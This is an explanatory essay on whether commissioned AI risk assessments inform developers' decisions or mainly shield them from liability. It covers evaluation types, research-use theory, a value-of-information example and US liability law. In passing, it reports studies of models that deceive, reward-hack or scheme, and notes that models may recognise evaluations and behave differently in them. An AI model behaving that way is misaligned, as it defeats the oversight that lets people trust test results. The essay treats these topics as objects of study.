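# Commissioned AI risk assessments: liability shields or decision inputs?

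## What commissioned AI risk assessments are and why their purpose is disputed

A commissioned AI risk assessment is a forecast, evaluation, review or audit of what an AI system can do or how dangerous it is, made by an outside party at the request of an AI developer or a government. The outside party may be a nonprofit laboratory, a consultancy, a university group or a state institute, and it may be paid or unpaid. The practice is young, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes leading companies as increasingly relying on it before they release a model. People disagree about what these assessments are for.

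In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let staff from the nonprofit lab Transluce work in its offices for six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will check how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model earns a high score without doing the task properly). Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves which staff take part and can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee.

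One reading is that OpenAI wants to learn from the assessments. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the day the company announced the programme that outside opinions on safety work would be "increasingly important and valuable". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three more assessors on similar terms: Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Safety researchers who spoke to NPR objected that the access was narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. That objection leads easily to a less generous reading, that OpenAI can now say four respected groups looked inside, whatever they find and whatever the company does next. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,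 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's voluntary choice of credible partners but still thought the pilot fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September.

### The developers and their documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. They also count a company as a developer if it substantially extends an existing frontier model, but not if it only builds a product on top of one.

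Most of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the capabilities they regard as dangerous and the steps they will take when a model reaches them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that all three tie decisions about release, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds, and use evaluations to judge where a model stands relative to those thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes the usual procedure in two stages. Staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help towards a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

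A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI classed all three models in the family as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but judged that none reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Outside assessors' results often reach the public through system cards, summarized in the developer's words.

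A risk report is the developer's own written argument about how much risk its models pose at a given date. The developer must combine test results with assumptions about users, attackers and safeguards to reach a conclusion about danger. Safety engineers call this kind of structured argument a safety case. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of them.

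### The kinds of assessment

The terms used for this work have no settled definitions. The researcher Elliot Jones told Lawfare that some specialists treat an audit as a kind of evaluation, while others treat an evaluation as a kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues offer workable definitions, in which verification means confirming a particular claim, evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and assessment covers both. It is still worth checking what the assessor actually did, since the report's label may not make this clear.

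A capability evaluation measures what a model can do in a dangerous field, such as answering questions about how to synthesise a toxin or carrying out long software tasks unaided. Testers often want a version with fewer safeguards, because a model's refusals reveal little about what it can do. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks, about two weeks before the system card appeared, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Scores from such tests are a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because users may find ways to get more out of it than the testers did. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) discusses this limit at length.

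A looser version has no fixed test set. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes asking biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a model and score how much practical help it gave. OpenAI calls this expert probing and distinguishes it from red-teaming, in which testers try to break a particular safeguard as an attacker would. Red-teaming does not measure capability. A highly capable model may resist every attack in the exercise, so a good result does not show that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

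A reviewer may assess a developer's risk argument without running any tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes several depths of review. Replication means running the developer's tests again, which is most useful when a model has landed just below a threshold. A methodology review checks whether a test measures the right thing. For example, a quiz about pathogens might measure knowledge of general microbiology but give little evidence of the ability to make a weapon. In a holistic review, the reviewer follows the whole chain from evidence to conclusion and looks for faults such as circular reasoning or treating the absence of evidence as evidence of absence. OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because the experiments involved large-scale retraining that few outsiders have the equipment to repeat. However, a reviewer who sees only documents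 learns how safeguards are supposed to work and may never learn how they work in practice.

An organisational audit examines the company itself. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They argue that tests of a single model can mislead because harm can also come from a model the company never releases, poor information security or bad internal decisions. Under their proposal, auditors would therefore see training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and would interview staff. Krywko reported in the *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody has yet settled what a rigorous audit must include.

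The Transluce pilot is an embedded assessment. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* defines these assessments by the assessor's employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, whereas most earlier evaluators tested models from outside. The definition does not limit what the assessor examines, so an embedded team can run capability evaluations, review a risk argument or audit the organisation. Transluce is reviewing methods, though it says its access is not employee-like.

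A consultancy report comes from a firm that sells professional advice, and it usually covers procedures and controls more than measurements of a model. The client writes the brief and normally decides who reads the report. The distinction between consultancy reports and other kinds of assessment is blurring. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator alongside the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and METR, which has begun embedded work at Anthropic.

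A capability forecast estimates, from trends or expert judgement, when AI models will be able to do something they cannot do today. An independent evaluation, by contrast, is what Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Buyers cannot check a forecast when they receive it, but governments and developers still ask for forecasts because a law or a new security system can take longer to prepare than the next model.

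| Kind of assessment | Who usually commissions it | Who receives it | Decisions it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | A developer, or a government institute working with one | The developer's safety staff; the public, through the system card | Release; the level of safeguards |
| Red-teaming | A developer | The staff who build the safeguards | Repairs to safeguards; the release date |
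| Review of a risk argument | A developer | Executives and the board; the public, if the reviewer may publish | Release; continued internal use; further testing |
| Organisational audit | A developer, by choice or under a legal duty | The board and executives; sometimes a regulator; the public, in shortened form | Training practices; internal use; security |
| Consultancy report | A developer or a government department | Managers or officials | Internal procedures; spending; policy |
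| Capability forecast | A government or a developer | Officials, legislators and planners | Law; when to train and when safeguards must be ready |

The last column depends on timing. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often received the finished model shortly before its public release. By then the developer's own employees might have been using it for some time. A finding could still delay the release or add a safeguard, but it came too late to affect earlier choices about training and internal use. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has negotiated an earlier start in a pilot with OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking at training, evaluations and internal use.

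Assessment is also moving into law. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and several developers have already pledged to work with outside evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* surveys other proposals, in which private bodies would certify models against set requirements or a government body would have the power to approve systems before release. Under such rules, an assessment could affect what a developer is allowed to do as well as what it chooses to do.

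### Shield or input

Skeptics distrust commissioned assessments because an outside report lets the commissioner say that it consulted experts. Suppose a company has fixed a release date and asks for a review. If the review is favourable, the company quotes it. If the review is critical, the company can say that it sought advice, weighed it and added a precaution. It does not have to change its plans in either case, and if something later goes wrong, part of the blame falls on the reviewers, who saw the model and did not stop it. An assessment used this way is a liability shield, meaning that it lowers the commissioner's legal or political exposure whatever the assessor finds. This can happen even when everyone is honest and the assessor's work is excellent. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a poorly constructed system could "do more to protect AI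 companies than people".

A harsher criticism comes from an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, who argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that evaluators shift the burden of proof. Given expert warnings that AI could cause human extinction, the adviser thinks developers should have to prove their work safe before they continue. Evaluation instead lets them proceed until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators also depend on the companies for access to models, including its timing and confidentiality terms, and the adviser argues that they therefore end up helping with public relations. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* looks at the politics of evaluations rather than their technical merits. It argues that almost everyone can easily support evaluations because they seem scientifically neutral and, as long as the requirements stay light, cost industry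 little.

The rival view is that an outside assessment is a decision input, meaning at least one possible finding would change what the commissioner does. Its defenders make two claims, either of which could be true without the other.

The first claim is that outsiders find errors. Brundage and colleagues argue that people who have built a system together tend to share assumptions and keep their doubts to themselves. Their employer is also trying to ship quickly while judging whether the system is safe, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. An outsider is not under that pressure, and one who has worked with several developers may recognise a fault that a single company has never seen. OpenAI gives a similar reason for inviting assessors, saying they protect against blind spots and "self-confirmation". If this claim is right, an assessment can be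 useful even if nobody outside the company reads it.

The second claim is that commissioned assessments inform people outside the company. Much of the evidence about a model's safety cannot be published because it would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, so customers, insurers and legislators have only the company's word. Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access so that they can see what it cannot publish and report their own conclusions. Investors rely on financial auditors in much the same way. A reader who replied to the ControlAI adviser's post added that lawmakers will find it easier to make outside evaluation compulsory if competent evaluators already exist.

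Both camps describe the same mechanism for credibility. A respected outside name makes private evidence believable, which also makes the report useful as a shield. One report can therefore serve both purposes at once. The Safety and Security Committee could read Transluce's complete findings and press OpenAI to rebuild its tests, while the company's representatives cite the published version to a legislator as proof of diligence. The commissioner's motives don't determine which purpose a report serves, either. A company may order a review to quiet its critics and then act on the findings, or order one sincerely and still release the model on the planned date regardless of what the review finds.

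## How to tell whether an assessment informed a decision

Since the 1970s, social scientists have studied what officials do with the research they commission, and have usually found that they do little with it. In a 1979 article summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, the evaluation researcher Carol Weiss described seven ways of thinking about how policymakers use research. The most familiar is problem-solving, in which officials face a choice, lack information and commission a study to supply it. Weiss thought this happened rarely, and wrote that most studies "appear to come and go without leaving any discernible mark" on policy. Problem-solving requires a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information, and people with the authority to make it. The findings must also be clear, arrive while those people are still deciding, and not conflict with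 strong political interests.

The release of an AI model meets several of these conditions better than most social policy does. A release has a launch date, somebody has to approve it, and the company's safety framework usually names the capabilities that matter. But test results are often ambiguous, and a finding against release conflicts with a strong commercial interest. Decisions about using a model inside the company fit the conditions less well. *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address by Weiss, describes decisions that build up through small steps in different offices, so that people recognise them as decisions only afterwards. If engineers gradually hand more of their work to an unreleased model, there may never be a meeting at which an assessment could change the outcome.

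### How organisations use expertise

The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes several types of research use, drawing mainly on Weiss. In instrumental use, decision-makers apply a finding directly, as when a company postpones a launch because a safeguard failed. In conceptual use, the finding changes how people think about a problem without settling a particular choice. A red-teaming report might leave the model it covers unchanged but persuade staff to design the next model's safeguards differently. Tactical use means citing research to support or oppose a specific proposal, and imposed use means applying evidence because a rule requires it. Some scholars add symbolic use, in which an organisation gathers information only to win support for a position it already holds or to delay acting.

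Instrumental use is the easiest kind of decision input to trace, because it connects one finding to one choice. Weiss thought conceptual use was probably more common.

People can use information symbolically without being cynical. In a 1981 article discussed in Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), Martha Feldman and James March observed that people in organisations "ask for reports and do not read them" and often act before the information they requested arrives. Managers know that others will judge their decisions in hindsight, so they collect more information than they can use. Information also signals competence, and a thick file makes a decision look careful even if nobody opened it. Organisations also gather a lot of information to watch for trouble, which may be worth having even though it affects a decision only when something needs correcting.

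The number of assessments a company commissions is a poor guide to how much they influence its decisions. *Between "Paralysis by Analysis" and "Extinction by Instinct"*, a study of firms published in MIT Sloan Management Review, suggests that conflict and uncertainty lead people to produce more analysis, which sometimes has little effect on what they decide.

*The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) distinguishes two symbolic functions. Legitimising use improves an organisation's standing by showing that it consults experts. A developer may gain legitimacy this way by announcing a partnership with respected evaluators. Substantiating use lends authority to a particular position, as when a developer quotes a favourable result in a dispute over a bill.

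Boswell's example is the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002, officially to supply research for immigration policy. Its study of asylum reception came out in May 2006, after the relevant directive had taken effect. The Commission expected another study, on voluntary return, to arrive several months after the ministerial discussions it might have informed. Few officials outside the group running the Network knew about its work, but the Commission printed large numbers of glossy brochures and sent them to members of the European Parliament, among others. Boswell chose an organisation and a policy field in which symbolic use was likely, so the case shows that symbolic use occurs but is weak evidence of how common it is.

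Boswell expects organisations to use knowledge instrumentally when their legitimacy depends on results, and symbolically when it depends on what they say and decide. Frontier developers fall into both groups, because customers soon notice if a model writes bad code, but nobody can directly observe a catastrophe that a company prevented.

The sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody can control, including one to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear meltdown. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents" because they persuade audiences that experts are in charge when those experts may have no relevant experience. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (University of Chicago Press), Clarke recalls that the oil industry in Alaska claimed it could handle a spill of 8.4 million gallons. Its plan assumed that evaporation,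 skimmers, dispersants and shoreline crews would deal with all but 100 of 4,000 barrels. Planners had applied assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water to a huge one with little change, and the government approved the documents.

In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) noted that Clarke never settled whether such documents have no effect or make disasters more likely by reducing vigilance. Guillén suspected they add to the danger. If so, a reassuring assessment of an AI model could be worse than no assessment. *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) extends the idea to reports written after a disaster, which often serve to prove that an authority has "done something".

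### What a finding is worth

Analysts can use decision theory to calculate whether an assessment could matter by estimating the value of information, which is the expected benefit of learning something before making a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that analysts usually measure this benefit in money when the decision-maker is neutral about risk. If no possible finding would change the choice, the information is worth nothing to that decision-maker, however accurate it is.

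Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model gains society 100 if the model is safe and loses 2,000 if it is dangerous, while holding it back gains and loses nothing. If the chance of danger is 3%, releasing the model untested has an expected value of 0.97 × 100 − 0.03 × 2,000 = 37, so without more information society should release it.

Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 such models, it flags 24 of the 30 dangerous ones and 97 of the 970 safe ones. Holding back every flagged model avoids 24 losses of 2,000 each (48,000 in total) and gives up 97 gains of 100 each (9,700 in total). The difference is 38,300, so the test is worth about 38 per model.

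A perfect test would be worth 60, because it would stop all 30 dangerous models without holding back any safe ones. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls the value of a perfect test the expected value of perfect information, and the value of an imperfect one, here 38, the expected value of sample information. Society should pay at most 38 for the imperfect test, including any losses from waiting for it. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to chemical toxicity tests, which differ in cost and duration.

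An assessor who wants the client to hire them again may be reluctant to raise alarms. If this assessor withholds half of the alarms, both true and false, the test stops 12 dangerous models and about 48 safe ones. Its value falls to about 19.

So far the person deciding has borne the whole loss. A developer usually bears only part of it, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Whoever decides should release the model only if the chance of danger is below a break-even point:

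break-even probability = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

For society, the break-even chance of danger is 100 ÷ 2,100, or 4.8%. If the developer gets the full gain of 100 but would bear only 200 of the loss, its break-even point is 100 ÷ 300, or 33%. An alarm from the test raises the chance of danger from 3% to about 20%, since 24 of the 121 flagged models are dangerous. The developer still does better by releasing the model, even though holding it back would be better for society.

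| Who decides | Loss they bear | Break-even chance of danger | Choice after an alarm (about 20%) | Value of the test to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 2,000 | 4.8% | Hold back | About 38 |
| Developer | 200 | 33% | Release | 0 |
| Developer whose liability the report halves | 100 | 50% | Release | 0 |

The developer may still want the report. Suppose commissioning an outside assessment would halve its liability in court, from 200 to 100. Whether the law offers such protection is a separate question. With a 3% chance of danger, that saves the developer 3 on average, whatever the assessor finds, so it would rationally pay up to 3 for a report it intends to ignore. The protection also raises its break-even point to 50%, so only an even more alarming finding would change its mind.

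By the same arithmetic, higher liability or a better test could turn this liability shield into a decision input. Without the protection, the developer would hold back a flagged model if it had to bear more than about 404 of the 2,000 loss, or if the test wrongly flagged fewer than about 5% of safe models. In the second case, a flagged model would have a more than 33% chance of being dangerous.

Real developers have options besides launching or cancelling. Suppose a safeguard costs 20 and makes a dangerous model safe, turning a loss of 200 into a gain of 100. At a 3% chance of danger, the safeguard is worth only 9 to the developer, who won't buy it. After an alarm, it is worth about 60, so the developer adds it. The test is therefore worth nearly 5 to the developer, even though an alarm would never make the developer cancel the launch.

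### Signs an outsider can check

Outsiders rarely know a developer's break-even point, but they can see some evidence of how it uses an assessment. Boswell looked at whether research fitted an organisation's needs, whether decision-makers took it up and how the organisation publicised it. For a commissioned AI assessment, that approach suggests five things to check, starting with timing.

A report that arrived after a launch cannot have informed that launch, though it may have informed the next one. Comparing dates therefore requires knowing which decision is in question and when the commissioner received the findings, which may be well before publication. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell what the decision was. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published safety case, an argument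 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They could not tell whether the company had used the argument in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as exploratory research. They recommend that reviewers ask at the outset which decision a safety case should support. Their review took about four person-months, which suggests that a thorough one would be hard to fit into the last days before a launch.

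An outsider can also look for a trigger, a predefined finding that obliges the commissioner to take a stated action. Without one, a company can see the result and then decide that it isn't serious enough to act on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows what a trigger might look like for cyber risk. It translates developers' thresholds into expected harm and compares ways of releasing a model. On its illustrative figures for June 2026, public access to the most advanced models would cause more harm than the acceptable range allows, and only internal use clearly falls below that range. Access for trusted customers could be acceptable if independent audits showed that customer checks, monitoring and other safeguards reduced the exposure enough, so this kind of release would depend on an audit finding. The paper treats this structure as more important than its estimates.

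The assessment should cover the main ways in which the model could cause serious harm. In the worked example, a test that examined only half of these ways would catch 12 dangerous models instead of 24 but might still flag 97 safe ones. Its value would fall from 38 to about 14, which is lower than if the assessor had dropped half the alarms. The Alaskan oil plan had a similar fault because it relied on experience with a smaller and easier problem.

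A reader can check an assessment's scope by listing the likely routes to harm before looking at the assessment's own list. Barrett and colleagues did this for the Gemini case. Google DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need top human-level stealth to do severe harm. The reviewers pointed to CrowdStrike's faulty software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. They also found that "internal deployment" was undefined, and might mean a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise some evaluations and behave differently in them, so even a test of the right risk can miss it.

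A commissioner's written response is stronger evidence if it covers the findings, identifies which ones the company accepts and lists the resulting actions. It should also distinguish changes to a document from changes to a plan. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 and then a version it received on March 3. It published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, so readers can follow how the argument developed. A better argument may be useful, but it does not show that Anthropic changed how it used the model.

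Public adverse findings also count in a commissioner's favour. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR also said it would publish a further review if changes in the public version of the report materially affected its opinions. A company that wanted only a favourable quotation would have reason to avoid such an arrangement.

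This is consistent with Boswell, who treats eagerness for publicity as a sign of legitimising use, because it matters what the company publicises. A company risks little by announcing that an assessment took place or by quoting a good result, but publicising an unfavourable conclusion can hurt it. Readers also need to know what has been left out. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

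### What the signs cannot prove

An assessment that was commissioned in good faith and confirms the company's plan looks much like one commissioned as a liability shield. In the worked example, the test raises no alarm for 879 of 1,000 models. A developer that would obey every alarm and a developer that would ignore them all both release those models. Even after five independent assessments, there is about a 52% chance that none has raised an alarm, in which case the two developers' records would be identical. The best evidence comes from cases in which an assessor found a problem, and outsiders may never hear about some of those.

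Companies can also produce these signs without changing much. They can set a trigger so high that no plausible result would reach it, or answer every finding in writing and carry on as before. Barrett and colleagues caution that a safety case improves understanding only if the organisation treats it as more than a compliance document. Conversely, an assessment can influence decisions without leaving these signs. Engineers may repair a fault while an evaluator is still testing, leaving few faults for the final report, or an executive may move a launch because of a confidential finding and never explain why. If the assessment changes how staff think about later models, its influence may be impossible to trace to any one decision.

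Motive is even harder to establish. The National Research Council observes that researchers cannot know what people who use evidence are thinking, and that those people probably cannot sharply distinguish their own uses of it. Boswell learned about officials' motives largely from interviews. Officials running the migration network stressed its usefulness to policy, while senior officials were more interested in support for the Commission's preferences. A company's safety staff, lawyers and executives may likewise have different reasons for ordering the same assessment. It is more practical to ask which finding would have changed the plan, and whether anyone wrote that down before the results came in.

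## When an assessment protects the party that commissioned it

In the worked example, a developer would pay for a report it intended to ignore if the report halved its liability. Under American law, a report can help limit liability in several ways. A company sued by an injured person can offer it as evidence of care. Directors sued by shareholders can argue that they relied on an expert. A legislature can also create a safe harbour, a rule that protects a party from liability if it has taken listed steps. How good the report has to be varies a great deal between these routes.

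### Evidence of reasonable care

Someone who sues a company for negligence must show that the company owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their injury by that failure. Courts judge care by what the company knew or should have known at the time, so a product that turns out to be dangerous does not prove negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand put the idea as an inequality. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution and

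cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

In the worked example, a safeguard costs 20, a dangerous model does 2,000 of harm, and the chance of danger is 3%. The expected harm is 60, which exceeds the cost of the safeguard, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent by Hand's formula. If the developer commissions the test that catches 80% of dangerous models and it raises no alarm, the expected harm falls to about 14, because only 6 of the 879 models that pass are dangerous. The developer can then reasonably skip the safeguard, and if disaster follows, the clean result is a real defence.

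A poor test would not give the same protection. When the test examines only half of the routes to harm, 891 models pass and 18 of them are dangerous. The expected harm after a clean result is about 40, twice the cost of the safeguard, so a developer that knew how little the test covered would still be negligent.

Judges and juries rarely have such numbers, and a respected assessor's name may impress them more than it should. Companies can also point to what their competitors do, but a court can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held the owners of tugboats without working radios responsible for barges lost in a storm, even though few tugs carried radios. An AI developer therefore cannot rely only on having bought the same review as its rivals. The injured person can also call other experts to attack the review, or use an alarming passage in it against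 the developer.

### Reliance on experts

Separately, directors worry that shareholders will sue them personally for approving a bad decision. More than half of listed American companies are incorporated in Delaware. *Fairness Opinions* (Davidoff, 2006) explains that directors there must inform themselves before they vote on selling the company. They breach this duty only through gross negligence. Under section 141(e) of the state's corporation law, directors are also "fully protected in relying in good faith" on reports from an officer, employee or outsider about matters the directors reasonably believe to be within that person's expertise.

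In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union invoked the protection of section 141(e) after approving a sale of the company. They had little more than a rough estimate of its value from the chief financial officer, which they did not question. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had breached their duty of care. It required adequate information about the company's value, which a careful internal valuation might have supplied without outside advice.

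Lawyers drew a simpler lesson and told boards to buy fairness opinions. A fairness opinion is a letter, usually from an investment bank, stating that a price is fair "from a financial point of view". Davidoff says boards went to banks instead of their own officers because officers often profit from a sale, and because a bank's involvement shifts potential liability from insiders to a party that is harder to hold responsible.

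The ruling's effect on demand is less clear than lawyers often assume. Davidoff reports that the share of target companies (those being bought) with a fairness opinion rose from 19% in 1985 to 42% in 1986. But the share averaged 57% over 1980–1985 and 55% over 1986–1989, so there was no lasting jump in the first few years. The practice later became standard. Kisgen, Qian and Song found in *Are fairness opinions fair?* (2009) that 80% of targets and 37% of acquirers obtained an opinion between 1994 and 2003. According to *How Do Multiple Regulators Regulate?* (2024), an opinion cost $500,000 to $750,000 on average in the 2000s.

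The letters commit the banks to very little. Davidoff notes that the letters almost never define fairness and typically disclaim any independent check of the client's information. The bank also has wide discretion in the valuation. A business that earns $100 million a year forever is worth $1 billion if the bank discounts future earnings at 10%, and about $1.11 billion at 9%. The same bank often arranges the merger and earns its fee only if the deal closes.

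Kisgen and colleagues found that fairness opinions affected deal outcomes when the acquirer obtained them, but not when the target did. Acquirers with an opinion paid a lower premium over the target's market price, and those with opinions from several advisers paid less still. Yet acquirers with an opinion had a 2.3% lower return when they announced the deal, which the researchers attribute to investor scepticism. A company may be more likely to buy an opinion when it expects its deal to look bad, so this difference does not show that the opinion lowered the return.

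Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, tried to remove that problem with a sample of 2,768 deals from 1996 to 2011. American stock exchanges require a shareholder vote when an acquirer issues more than 20% new shares to pay for a deal, and acquirers just above that threshold were much more likely to obtain an opinion than those just below it. Liu compared the two groups, found that opinions raised returns, and concluded that acquirers buy them for information. This is evidence for the decision-input view, although crossing the threshold also gives shareholders a vote, which might itself improve deals.

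The evidence that legal risk shapes what the opinions contain is better for targets. Two changes to Delaware law in 2007 made it easier and more rewarding for a target's shareholders to challenge a price as too low. *Litigation Risk and Strategic M&A Valuation* (Yost, 2024) compares Delaware targets with targets based elsewhere, before and after the changes. If banks wanted to protect their clients, they would value Delaware targets lower after the changes, to make the agreed price look generous.

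Banks chose cheaper companies for comparison, and the measure of this choice fell by 16.2% relative to the sample average. Valuations based on future earnings fell by 5.2% relative to the deal price. The drop was larger where managers had conflicts of interest, and valuations recovered after Delaware courts made lawsuits over deals less attractive in 2015 and 2016. The lower valuations also seem to have offered protection. Petitions asking a judge to set a different price rose by 7.0% among Delaware targets with low valuations and by 11.4% among those with high ones.

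An AI developer's directors could use section 141(e) in the same way if shareholders sued them over a disastrous release. It would not protect the company from claims by people its model had injured. In theory the directors would need to understand the report they relied on. In 1986 a federal appeals court applying New York law faulted a board for relying "baldly" on a fairness opinion, but Davidoff found that Delaware's courts later accepted reliance with little or no inquiry. AI evaluators usually lack a bank's stake in closing the deal (Transluce, for instance, takes no payment from OpenAI), so their reports may be less prone to this bias. However, they often have as much freedom as banks do in choosing what to measure.

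### Illinois's SB 3444

A safe harbour can remove the need to persuade a court that anyone was careful. State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in Illinois on February 4, 2026. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A model counts as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations or its computing cost exceeded $100 million.

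The developer would escape liability if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at release. The developer would, however, write the protocol itself.

The requirements for that document were light:

- A "high-level summary" would do for the tests, the risk thresholds and the safeguards.
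- For each threshold, the developer had to give only an illustrative account of actions it "may take".
- It had to state "whether and how" it would use third parties, so it could comply by stating that it used none.
- It could redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information.

The publication condition would also not apply if the developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a suitable protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The agency's findings would not affect the protection. Complying with a similar framework in another state would also count, and the act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

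The bill would have ended claims for ordinary negligence over the worst harms, but it would not have protected reckless developers. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer could lose its protection if an alarming outside report proved that it knew of the risk. A developer that never commissioned a report would be safer in court. The bill therefore gave developers a reason to avoid thorough reports, which is worse than rewarding empty ones.

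OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill, arguing against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and saying state laws could help if they moved towards a federal system (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Fortune that transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The same article, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), quotes two law professors. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Gabriel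 Weil of Touro University said the bill offered "near total protection" in exchange for a very weak requirement. PPC Land reports that even Cunningham thought it "highly unlikely" that sweeping relief would survive in the final version.

In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that OpenAI did "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (quoted in *It's just a bill*, Miller, 2026). Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed the bill to bring state and national standards closer together and had said nothing about liability, and that some people had taken this silence as an endorsement. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company's August 2025 letter to California's governor, gives that account some support. But protection from liability was the central provision of SB 3444, and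 a company that testifies for such a bill without mentioning that provision can expect people to assume it approves.

The Illinois General Assembly's record of *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 without voting on it. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, a bill requiring outside audits, which Illinois later enacted.

### What other laws reward

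Under an early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, the state's attorney general would designate private verifiers, and a developer whose model had a verifier's certificate would gain protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The quality of a verifier's work would matter mainly when the attorney general decided whether to designate the verifier or withdraw its designation. An injured person who sued the developer would have to overcome the certificate.

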